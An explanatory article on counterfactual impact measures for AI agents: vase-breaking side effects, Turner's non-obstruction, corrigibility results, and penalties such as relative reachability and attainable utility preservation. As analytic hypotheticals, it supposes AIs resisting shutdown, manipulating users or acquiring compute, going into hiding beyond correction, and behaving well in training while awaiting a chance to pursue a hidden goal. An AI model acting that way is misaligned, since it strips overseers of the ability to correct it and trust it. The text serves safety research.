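# Counterfactual impact measures for AI agents, and whether they need to refer to the agent's intentions

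## What impact, goals and intentions mean here

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an artificial agent changes the world beyond what its task requires. AI safety researchers have proposed several as a partial safeguard for systems with incomplete instructions. Counterfactual impact measures compare what happens when the agent acts, or what people can then achieve, to what would have happened or been achievable without it. Researchers disagree about whether such a measure can work without referring to what the agent is trying to do.

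*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker. An observer can work out what the robot changed by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed still. To judge whether the robot meant to make that change, the observer needs some view about why it moved as it did.

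### What a task description leaves out

The designer could deduct points for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues argue that this would not cover the many other ways the robot could disrupt the room, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Nobody can list every such disruption in advance. If the reward covers only one aspect of the world, the agent has no incentive to preserve the others and may do major damage for a tiny gain on the task. The designer wanted the robot to move the box within the limits of common sense, which nobody has written down.

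*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment generally. Designers can think through the task part fairly easily because they build the system for a particular job, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for the environment part. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. That holds on average at best. Amodei and colleagues concede that an agent has no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They also see a practical advantage in the general approach. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job, so a check that works for a cleaning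 robot might also work for a painting robot.

A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's task did not require. The broken vase is one because the robot could have gone round it. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who has worked on several of these measures, described the research on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated and hard to specify, but a heuristic such as "have little impact" might be easier to capture. It might at least stop a system told to make paperclips from converting the Earth into them.

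Side effects can matter even when they cause no visible damage. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test environment in which the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one allows it to be moved back. The box is undamaged either way, but the shortest route limits what anyone can do with it afterwards. Many impact measures try to quantify this loss of options, which requires a few terms from decision theory.

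### States, policies and goals

A state is a description of the world at one moment, including where the robot, the box and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it may face. A goal, or payoff function, assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better meet the goal. Someone who wants flowers on the table tonight might have a goal that assigns 1 to an evening with flowers in a vase and 0 to an evening without.

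Since outcomes are usually uncertain, the useful quantity is the expected value, found by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* gives the example of a bet that wins 100 or loses 80 with equal probability. Its expected value is 100 × ½ − 80 × ½ = 10, which is higher than the 0 from declining.

Attainable utility is the value that a given person or agent can expect to achieve for a given goal from a given situation. Suppose the flower-lover is certain to achieve her goal for the evening while the vase is whole, so her attainable utility is 1. Once it breaks she has, say, a 40% chance of finding another before dinner, and her attainable utility drops by 0.6, to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If she had only wanted the box moved, the robot's trip would not have lowered her attainable utility and would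 probably have raised it. Attainable utility also depends on ability, so it would barely fall for a potter with a spare vase in the workshop.

An impact measure also depends on whose attainable utility goes into the formula. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, that several well-known measures track what the agent itself can still achieve. Others track what the human can achieve. Non-obstruction, for instance, requires that switching the AI on does not lower the human's attainable utility for any goal in a chosen set.

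The flower-lover's loss of 0.6 is counterfactual because it is the difference between the actual world and one that didn't happen. If a cat was about to knock the vase off its stand anyway, the robot made little difference to her, even though it broke the vase. The baseline is the comparison world or state that represents the absence of the agent's actions. The deviation measure is the formula that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. Researchers often multiply that number by a weight and subtract the result from the agent's task reward, which gives the robot an incentive to go around the vase.

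### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

That calculation does not depend on why the robot hit the vase. But people care a good deal about reasons when they judge one another's conduct, and they draw distinctions that a count of broken vases does not capture.

An agent intends an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about, as an end or as a means. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a practical test, which they then formalise: an agent intended an effect if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to produce the effect too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn whatever he did, he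 would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew about it.

A robot that is merely in a hurry resembles Bob. If the vase were certain to break whichever way the robot went, it would still take the direct route. But if the vase blocks the only doorway and the robot smashes it to get through, the robot intends the smashing, because it is a means to its goal. Similarly, on Ward and colleagues' account, a robot sent for coffee intends to resist being switched off if staying on is a necessary step in its plan, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

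A foreseen but unintended effect is one the agent expects but does not act to bring about, like the loss of Alice's car. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Criminal lawyers call this oblique intent, and English courts have in some cases accepted it as enough for murder. Ashton expects oblique intent to matter more for algorithms than direct intent, since an algorithm with a single objective is more likely to do harm while pursuing something else than to aim at harm. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) responds to the concern that a definition limited to direct intent lets unacceptable outcomes pass as mere side effects.

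Ordinary language is looser still, because "he did it intentionally" covers more than "he intended it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On this view, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. Whether a measure needs to refer to intention can therefore depend on which sense the speaker means. For impact measures, the relevant sense is the narrower one, acting in order to bring something about.

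An agent can also cause effects that it does not foresee. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that agents in the real world often operate on models that ignore parts of their surroundings, and that some incompleteness is inevitable. If the robot's model of the room contains no vase, the robot neither intends nor foresees the breakage, but the flower-lover's loss is still 0.6.

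### Aims and beliefs

Ward and colleagues use a case from the philosophical literature in which Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the drive to his uncle's house, he grows so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis got the result he wanted but did not intend it, because he had no idea who was in the road. Wanting an outcome and causing it is therefore not enough to intend it, because the agent's beliefs must also connect the two.

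Decision theorists represent an agent's goals and beliefs separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as having a utility function, which assigns numbers to consequences, and a probability function, which assigns numbers between 0 and 1. The utilities represent what the agent wants, and the probabilities represent what it considers likely. A robot that does not care about the vase may drive the same route as one that does not know about it. Showing them the vase would help only with the second robot, and then only if it has some reason to avoid breaking things.

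There is good reason for an impact measure to use an agent's beliefs, and it can do so without referring to the agent's goals. Lifting a finger now may change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds and change who is born. Naiff and Goel therefore conclude that a sensible measure should count only impact that is to some extent predictable, and that the agent should use its own model of the world to make the prediction.

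Reading an agent's expectations is not always possible, though. Ashton notes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. They learn which actions have worked well, and have reached superhuman play in several games that way. Foreseen and unforeseen effects are hard to tell apart in such a system because there is no forecast to inspect. Ashton also raises the possibility that an algorithm with a distorted estimate of some risk might not be judged to have intended the harm. A measure that relies on the agent's own predictions has the same weakness, because it will understate the impact of an agent that underestimates the damage.

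### The same-policy test

It is hard to define precisely what it means for a measure to "rely on intention". One way to define it is the same-policy test, under which a measure does not rely on intention if two agents with the same policy, in the same world, always get the same score.

Suppose the vase always stands on the direct path through a room. One robot cares only about speed, and the other was built to deliver boxes and destroy vases. They make the same movements at the same moments in every situation that can arise in this room, so they have the same policy. A measure that compares the flower-lover's prospects with and without the robot gives each robot 0.6. It would also give equal scores to any other two robots that behaved alike, so it passes. A measure that counted only intended damage would give the first robot 0 and the second 0.6, so it fails.

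Some moral judgements fail this test by design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may permit the second, even when both are equally certain to kill the same number of civilians. Even unintended harm must be in proportion to the good, and plausible versions of the doctrine require the agent to keep it as small as possible.

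That last requirement suggests a practical use for knowing an agent's aims. People who regret a harm tend to look for ways to avoid it, and the two robots differ in a similar way. If someone moves the vase a metre off the path, the speedy robot drives past it, while the other makes a detour to hit it. A measure that ignores intentions will score them differently in the rearranged room, but it cannot tell them apart from the first room alone. Someone who has watched the robots only in the first room therefore has a reason to ask about their aims, even if the score does not depend on the answer.

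A measure that passes the test does not depend on the agent's aims, but one that fails might not depend on them either. For example, a measure might count only the damage that the agent itself predicted. If two robots move identically but only one knows about the vase, the measure gives them different scores and fails, even though it does not refer to aims. Testing whether a measure depends on aims requires holding the robots' beliefs and policy fixed and varying only their aims.

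Whether a measure depends on human values is a separate question. Krakovna recalls an example from Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on low-impact AI, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Perhaps nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if it is some special kind. The agent's policy and intentions can be the same in both cases, but the score should differ because people care about only one of the buckets. Krakovna has doubts about this example, but she thinks a useful measure that ignores human values is probably impossible. Naiff and Goel describe what could go wrong with a purely physical measure. An AI might work out that its actions have nudged the Earth slightly, enough to shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

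A rule can also require knowledge of an agent's aims but not of human values. For example, a rule that penalised every change an agent intended, welcome or unwelcome, would penalise a robot for deliberately watering a dying plant. Intentions and values are harder to separate when people judge what was intended. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, indicate that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A measure built on such judgements would therefore also depend on human values, even if its designers did not want it to.

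## The view that only effects on people's goals count

In 2020 Alex Turner tried to explain why AI safety researchers hope to build corrigible systems. In his usage, a corrigible AI lets people change its policy and does not manipulate them. He concluded that people want this property because it protects their ability to pursue their goals, and he proposed a measure of that protection that does not refer to what the AI wants.

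His argument starts from a claim he had developed in an earlier essay, *Attainable Utility Theory*, that people care about an event only if it changes their ability to get what they want. The flower-lover minds the broken vase because she is now less likely to have flowers on the table tonight. If the theory is right, an AI matters to people only through the changes it makes to their attainable utility, regardless of how or why those changes come about.

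### The on/off game

Turner presents the idea as a game between a human and an AI. The human first decides whether to switch the AI on. If the AI is off, the human chooses between two outcomes, donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs. The human can't reach pancakes alone, so the AI has something to offer.

A human policy function, pol(P), gives the policy that the human would follow if their goal were P. If P is painting the walls blue, pol(P) is the human's best plan for doing so. The function is meant to reflect the fact that some people plan better than others.

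Let V(P, on) be the value that pol(P) can expect to attain for goal P once the AI is on and following its own policy. Let V(P, off) be the value that pol(P) can expect with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a goal set S if

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S.

The impact on P is V(P, on) − V(P, off). The AI is impact aligned with P if this difference is positive and impact unaligned if it is negative. Turner calls non-obstruction a weak form of impact alignment because it also allows a difference of zero. An AI is maximally impact aligned with P if no other policy available to it would make V(P, on) higher.

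He adds a few adjustments. The inequality can allow a very small loss, so that trivial setbacks do not count as obstruction. The calculation should cover a reasonable period, such as a year, before some other powerful AI changes the world anyway. Strictly, the condition should hold at later points in the game as well as when the AI is switched on. S should also exclude silly goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which every AI obstructs.

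Suppose the human might have either of two goals. Under the first, pancakes are worth 10, donuts 4 and dogs 1. Under the second, dogs are worth 10, donuts 3 and pancakes 0. With the AI off, a human with the first goal picks donuts and gets 4, and one with the second picks dogs and gets 10. If the AI always brings pancakes, its impact is 10 − 4 = +6 on the first goal and 0 − 10 = −10 on the second. The AI is non-obstructive if S contains only the first goal, and obstructive if S contains both. The gain on the first goal does not offset the loss on the second, because the inequality must hold for each goal separately.

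| What the AI does once it is on | Impact on the pancake goal | Impact on the dog goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always brings pancakes | 10 − 4 = +6 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Always brings donuts | 4 − 4 = 0 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Always brings dogs | 1 − 4 = −3 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Lets the human choose any of the three | 10 − 4 = +6 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

None of the first three policies passes for both goals. Turner concedes that his small game is unfair to the AI, since whatever it picks will interfere with somebody's preferences. Once the AI is on, the human's goal no longer affects the outcome, which depends entirely on whether the designers gave the AI the right policy.

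The last row of the table requires a longer game, in which the AI can hand the final move back to the human. The AI still has only one policy, which cannot depend directly on a goal it does not know. But the human's policy does depend on the goal, so the AI can protect many goals at once by leaving the human some control. Turner thinks this can work even for a goal and its exact opposite. An AI that gave someone a lot of money and then shut itself off would help them with either goal, as long as they were competent enough to spend the money well.

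### Attainable utility across many goals

A table of thousands of possible goals would be unwieldy, so Turner draws a graph. The horizontal axis lists the goals, including paperclips, human values, blue paint and torture, and the vertical axis shows the human's attainable utility for each. One line represents the world with the AI off and another the world with it on. The AI is non-obstructive for the goals where the "on" line is at or above the "off" line.

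He draws the "off" line as nearly flat because he assumes people can make some progress on most goals if they try, though Joe Collman has disputed this. He then adds lines for various AIs. One AI specialises in painting things blue, helps people gather resources for many other purposes, and refuses to cooperate with torturers. Its line peaks high at blue paint, runs a little above the "off" line for most goals, and drops steeply at torture. This AI is non-obstructive for any S that excludes torture.

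A powerful AI that only wants paperclips produces a very different line, with a tall spike at paperclips and almost nothing elsewhere. This can happen without the AI disliking any other goal, because money, materials, energy and freedom from interference are useful for making paperclips, and people need them for nearly everything else. In his 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said he would expect most of the straightforward ways for an AI to gain power to involve taking it from people, because people already compete for power and are unlikely to have left much of it unclaimed. The designers would have to place the spike exactly on the human's goal, and a small error in specifying it could leave the human with very little.

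Some mathematics supports Turner's picture. He treats power as the average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution, and he and his colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the best policy for most goals keeps more options open. On AXRP he gave the example of Pac-Man, where being eaten by a ghost leads to one ending and surviving leads to many, so most goals about how the game ends favour surviving. The theorems cover agents that behave optimally and can observe their whole environment. Turner said that the paper alone should not greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk from real systems. The spike on his graph is a sketch of what he expects and isn't based on measurements.

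The spike also depends on how capable people are. If they were superintelligent, turning on a superintelligent paperclip maker might do them little harm, because they could work around it. Designers' good intentions do not remove the problem. An AI that seized control to enforce the values people held on the day they activated it would obstruct most other goals, including ones people might adopt later. Less capable systems can also be obstructive if they gradually reduce people's control over the future. Turner considered calculators and the AI systems of 2020 non-obstructive.

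Turner uses the term "empowering AI" for an AI that increases people's ability to achieve goals across the whole range, then leaves them to decide what to do with their new abilities. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) turns a similar idea into an objective for AI agents, which would promote a combined measure of human power without fully maximizing it. The paper cautiously concludes that this objective might be beneficial and safer than giving agents a utility function directly.

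### Why intention drops out

Calculating the impact on a goal in the pancake game requires the rules of the game, the AI's policy, the human policy function and the goal. The AI's reasons for bringing pancakes are not part of the calculation. The definition assumes only that the AI has a policy, so the AI does not have to be pursuing anything.

Turner therefore says that the criterion does not depend on the AI's intentions. He applies it to the downstream effects of tool AIs, meaning software that people use and that has no aims of its own, and also to hiring decisions. A company could compare what it can achieve with and without a new accountant. The accountant's motives, such as love of the company or desire for the salary, would affect the comparison only through what the accountant does.

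He also imagines an AI that bitterly resents a Facebook user for not sharing a meme that welcomes the machines as overlords. If the AI's policy still leaves people better able to reach their goals, it is impact aligned. But it is not intent aligned, because it makes no honest effort to find out what people want and bring it about.

Non-obstruction passes the same-policy test. Suppose a resentful AI and a devoted one have the same policy in the same world. They make the same moves at every point of the game, and pol(P) responds in the same way, so V(P, on) is equal for both AIs for every P. V(P, off) is also equal. The two AIs therefore have the same impact for every P, so either both are non-obstructive with respect to S or neither is.

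The test requires the human's beliefs to stay fixed. If someone learned of the AI's resentment and stopped using it, the outcome would change, but so would their beliefs, and the two cases would no longer take place in the same world. Intention could also matter because of the human's goals. A lonely person might want a companion who is sincerely fond of them, and two AIs with identical policies could differ in how well they satisfy that wish. Turner attaches payoffs to the final outcomes of the game, which usually excludes such cases. But the inequality itself allows goals about the AI's motives, so non-obstruction is independent of the AI's intentions only when the goals in S are.

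Carey and Everitt (2023) say in *Human Control* that definitions based on behaviour are easier to test, because the tester needs no access to the agent's internals and does not have to assume that the agent is maximising anything.

Turner does not deny that AIs can have intentions or that researchers should study them. He uses separate terms for what an AI tries to do and what actually happens:

| | Alignment | Corrigibility | Non-obstruction |
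|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | The AI actually makes good things happen. | No exact equivalent, because corrigibility is a property of policies and not of states. The nearest thing is that people do end up able to correct the AI. | The AI actually does not lower people's attainable utility. |
| **Intent** | The AI tries to make good things happen. | The AI tries to let people correct it, without manipulating them. | The AI tries not to lower people's attainable utility. |

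An AI that sincerely wants to help may still leave people worse off if it has a badly mistaken picture of the world. In Turner's account, good intentions are useful because they make good effects more likely. An AI that tries to be correctable will probably be correctable, which makes it more likely to be non-obstructive for a wide range of goals. This protects people who cannot say exactly what their real goal is.

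The argument is easiest to challenge at its first step, where Turner asks what people could possibly care about besides their ability to get what they want and treats the answer as obvious. A defender of the doctrine of double effect would reply that aiming at a harm can be wrong even when the result is no worse than if the harm had been accidental. Turner's definition does not refute that reply, because it covers only effects on people's ability to get what they want. Researchers can still use it to describe one important kind of harm precisely without settling the dispute.

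### Manipulation as an outcome

Turner defines manipulation by its results, even though people usually think of a manipulator as someone with a purpose. That usual view makes manipulation look like a hard case for a measure that ignores aims. In Turner's account, a manipulative policy reliably steers a person towards a certain kind of action regardless of what that person wants. If a shopper asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever kind they preferred to begin with, he would say that the AI is probably manipulating the shopper.

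We cannot tell this from a single purchase. A shopper who wanted blue shoes all along and bought them has lost nothing. But if the same shopper had wanted black shoes, and would have bought them without the AI, then ending up with blue shoes with the same AI present is a loss. If S includes the wish for black shoes, the AI is obstructive. An AI that did not manipulate the shopper would leave them able to act on either preference.

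Non-obstruction rules out manipulation only if it leaves people worse off for some goal in S. Carey and Everitt identify the same gap in their own, stricter definition of a controllable agent. An AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure benefits them more than the manipulation harms them, their attainable utility still rises. A person who objects to manipulation even when it comes with a cure for cancer would need a goal in S that counts manipulation itself as a harm.

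### Corrigibility and non-obstruction compared

Turner thinks that an AI which people can correct to their satisfaction will generally be non-obstructive. If it starts doing something they dislike, they can stop it or change its policy, whatever their goal is. The exception is an AI that acts so quickly that it can do lasting damage before people react, even if it has no inclination to resist correction or manipulate anyone. He raised the same worry about corrigibility earlier, in his series *Reframing Impact*.

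An AI can also be corrigible without being good. Turner gives the example of an AI that hurts one randomly chosen person each day and otherwise does nothing. It is corrigible because it never prevents anyone from switching it off or modifying it, but it is neither impact aligned nor intent aligned.

Non-obstruction can also hold without corrigibility. For example, an AI might go into hiding, pay people back for the little energy it uses, and destroy itself once they have built a friendlier one. People couldn't correct it in the meantime, but they would be no worse off. The empowering AI described earlier could also be beyond correction. Turner finds it odd to object to this if the AI really does leave the future to people. He still recommends building AIs that people can correct, because designers can rarely know in advance that an AI is non-obstructive for a wide set of goals.

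Michael Dennis suggested in response that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt examined this mathematically in a simplified setting where a human can ask an AI to shut down. They call the AI obedient if it always shuts down on request, and the human vigilant if the human requests shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse for the human in expectation than stopping it. They then consider changes in the human's goals and behavior that do not undermine vigilance, and prove that an AI is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant.

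In one example, a chatbot manipulates the user's instruction and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It has also worked out what the user really wants, so it always shuts down when that would be better for the user. It serves the user's present goal well. But if the user simply wanted the chatbot to obey, its policy would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for shutting down. The chatbot is therefore obstructive, even though it may never harm its actual user.

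The theorem does not contradict Turner's example of the AI in hiding, because the theorem covers an extremely wide range of goals. To prove that a disobedient AI is obstructive, Carey and Everitt construct a goal for which its disobedience does as much harm as they like. If S leaves such goals out, an AI that nobody can correct may still qualify as non-obstructive.

Carey and Everitt also use a different comparison from Turner's. They compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has begun to act, so an AI could pass by making itself indispensable. They point out this weakness and add a requirement of caution, under which shutting the AI down must not leave the human below a neutral level of welfare. Turner's inequality compares the AI with a world in which it was never turned on. An AI that destroyed people's other sources of electricity and then supplied their power would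 look valuable under Carey and Everitt's comparison but obstructive under Turner's, because people would still have their old power stations if the AI had never been turned on.

### The limits Turner set

Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about alignment and does not claim that it explains how to build an AI. To apply it directly, a designer would need a function specifying how a human would act for every goal in S, both with the AI and without it, and nobody can write one down. The definition depends on what would happen after the AI is activated, and it does not require the AI to model the human or even to hold accurate beliefs. For the same reason, it counts unforeseeable accidents, and an AI that destroys people who were already doomed can still satisfy it.

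Even if the definition of impact doesn't refer to the agent's intentions, designers still have to account for human values. Turner cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that an AI would need to know something about human values to avoid the strongest forms of manipulation. In Turner's framework, this is because the AI has to know which kinds of persuasion help people act on their goals and which exploit their weaknesses in order to keep attainable utility from falling.

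Turner also assumes that a human goal can be written as a payoff function, which he admits is unrealistic. Real people contradict themselves, change their minds and often have no settled preference between two outcomes. Without a payoff function, V(P, on) and V(P, off) may have no definite values to compare. Turner accepts that impact non-obstruction might then be incoherent, and that researchers would have to rely on some form of intent non-obstruction or intent alignment instead. An AI could still try to stay out of people's way even if no formula could measure exactly how far it had succeeded.

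This is a large concession. It means Turner has shown that an impact measure does not need to refer to the agent's intentions when the humans affected are simplified ones with well-defined goals, but has left open whether this holds for real people. He expressed related doubts on the AXRP podcast in 2021, when he said that objective maximisation is not necessarily a good model of humans and their goals.

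### Turner's later view of impact measures

Turner once had high hopes for research on impact measures. In *Reframing Impact*, he suggested that an impact measure might keep a powerful AI with a flawed objective from doing great damage, which no earlier safeguard could do. He contrasted this approach with value learning, in which an AI infers what people want. If value learning fails, a safeguard that depends on it fails too, but an impact measure that assumes nothing about the AI's objective might still work.

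By the time of the AXRP interview, he had split that hope into a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version was to stop a robot from breaking things while it does its job, and he still wanted researchers to try his method for this, attainable utility preservation, in more realistic simulations. He said he was no longer as excited about the ambitious version, which was to let a highly capable AI do useful work under an imperfect objective by limiting how much it changed the world.

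One of his reasons was that a better formula would not stop competing firms from allowing too much impact. He imagined an AI with a knob that controls how much impact it may have. Even if the knob worked perfectly, each firm would be under pressure to turn it up a little further than its rivals, and with many firms deciding separately, he expected somebody to turn it too far.

Another difficulty was that an impact measure built around what people can achieve needs an account of the actions open to them. Turner said this involved many tricky problems that he did not know how to deal with. Non-obstruction depends on the same information. He was also leaning against the idea that anyone could cleanly stop an AI from seeking power while still building it to maximise a utility function. He saw some promise in agents that choose whichever action a human is predicted to approve of, though he did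 not fully endorse them.

He also said that impact measures do not address inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers specified. He considered this more pressing than finding the right goal to specify. Such a system might behave well in training while waiting for a chance to act on its real goal. Non-obstruction would still score it by its whole policy, including what it would do when that chance came. But people who had watched it only in training would be in no better position than someone who had seen the two delivery robots only in the first room.

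## Impact penalties built into an agent's objective

Non-obstruction judges an AI from outside, and the AI need not know that anyone is applying the test. An impact penalty goes into the agent's own objective, usually in the form

total reward = task reward − weight × impact.

The agent needs an impact formula that it can calculate while choosing an action. It can't calculate non-obstruction, because nobody can write down the human policy function. Researchers have used simpler quantities instead, such as the probabilities of future events or the agent's own ability to reach various states and goals.

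Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they subtract a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible changes. A ban would stop a robot from ever making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. A penalty lets the robot break eggs when the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but discourages it from smashing a vase in its way to save a few seconds.

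### What the weight does

Suppose the robot loses 2 points of task reward by walking round the vase and gains 50 by making an omelette, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as an impact of 0.5. A penalty weight of 10 deducts 5 points for each breakage, so the robot spares the vase and makes the omelette. With a weight below 4 it breaks the vase, and with a weight above 100 it leaves the eggs alone. The impact formula scores both breakages the same, so the robot treats them differently only because of the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe this balance between reward and penalty as a way to tell intended effects from unintended ones, but the intentions are the designer's.

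With a penalty weight of zero, the agent pursues only its task reward. With a very high weight it does nothing, provided that doing nothing counts as no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they doubt that this is safe. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions, and the next might take the weight past the useful range and into the dangerous one. There may be no useful range, because news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the development of later AIs, and every useful act would then have a large impact. Naiff and Goel add that the operators may not notice when they have lowered the weight too far, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

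Krakovna and colleagues tested eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever gave the best results on a performance score that was hidden from the agent and represented the designer's true preferences. Designers can write such a score for a toy world, but impact penalties are meant for situations in which nobody can. The choice of weight can therefore bring human values into the agent's objective even when the impact formula leaves them out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight while the agent is running, with statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, although somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

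### A world in which the AI stays off

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as U = u − μR, where u measures performance on the task, R is the impact penalty and μ is its weight. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily. Otherwise a huge gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for a huge impact.

To define R, they imagine that the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. The AI compares the futures it expects given X and given not-X.

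The two futures will always differ in the position of some particles. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world w by a list of values, V_w, for millions or billions of chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same list count as the same world. The penalty is

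R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X) |.

P(V_w | X) is the probability of that list of values if the AI is on, and P(V_w | not-X) is its probability if the AI is off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any list. If one list has a probability of 30% with the AI off and 32% with it on, and no other list's probability changes by more, R is 0.02.

The idea is to include so many variables that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. People need not care about any particular variable. They don't have to measure the variables either, because the AI uses its own estimates.

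Those estimates also deal with accidents of history. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter votes differently as a result and swings an election. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as a high impact, and the formula doesn't if the AI could not have predicted it. They note that the limits of prediction help to separate small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones. The AI's beliefs alone can therefore make some of the distinctions that people usually make by looking at intention, but not all of them, because an effect can be predictable without being deliberate. For example, the formula would count the damage to Alice's car in full against Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money.

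A variant of the penalty uses goals instead of physical variables:

R = max over u′ and f of | E(u′ | f, X) − E(u′ | f, not-X) |.

Here u′ is any goal in a large set, f is any collection of facts about the world, and E is the expected value. R is high if learning that the AI was on would change the expected score for even one goal. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a set that covers everything humans may care about, with other goals added as a precaution. Like Turner, they exclude goals about whether the AI is on. But their formula measures how well each goal is likely to be met as events unfold, whereas Turner's measures how well a person with that goal could do.

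Any of these penalties would also block large effects that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein address this by using two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each is penalised only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses without the other coordinate, so supplying the right number has little impact. With both AIs on, the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

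### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by the states that the agent can no longer get to. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where π is a policy, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the best route takes two steps, the reachability is 0.9² = 0.81. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. If γ is 1, distance does not matter and only permanent losses count.

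Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ over y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

The current state is s, the baseline state is s′, and n is the number of states. Because of the maximum with 0, any state that has become easier to reach adds 0.

If the robot can stand in four places in a room and the vase is either whole or broken, there are eight states. With γ = 1, all eight have a reachability of 1 while the vase is whole, since the robot can still break it later. Breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the four whole-vase states to 0 and leaves the other four at 1, so its impact is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0)/8 = 0.5. Walking round the vase would have an impact of 0.

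A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Any irreversible act would receive the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this problem by measuring the share of states that the agent can no longer reach. With two vases, the room has sixteen states. Breaking one vase makes eight of them unreachable, for an impact of 0.5, and breaking both makes twelve unreachable, for an impact of 0.75.

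The increases shrink quickly, though. In a room with ten vases, breaking the last one after the other nine adds about 0.001, which understates the loss to its owner. This figure comes from counting every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, which would bring human values into the formula. The exact calculation also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

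### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than the agent's task, used only to measure its impact. Their method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. For an agent in state s that is considering action a, they define

Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

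Scale(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅),

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

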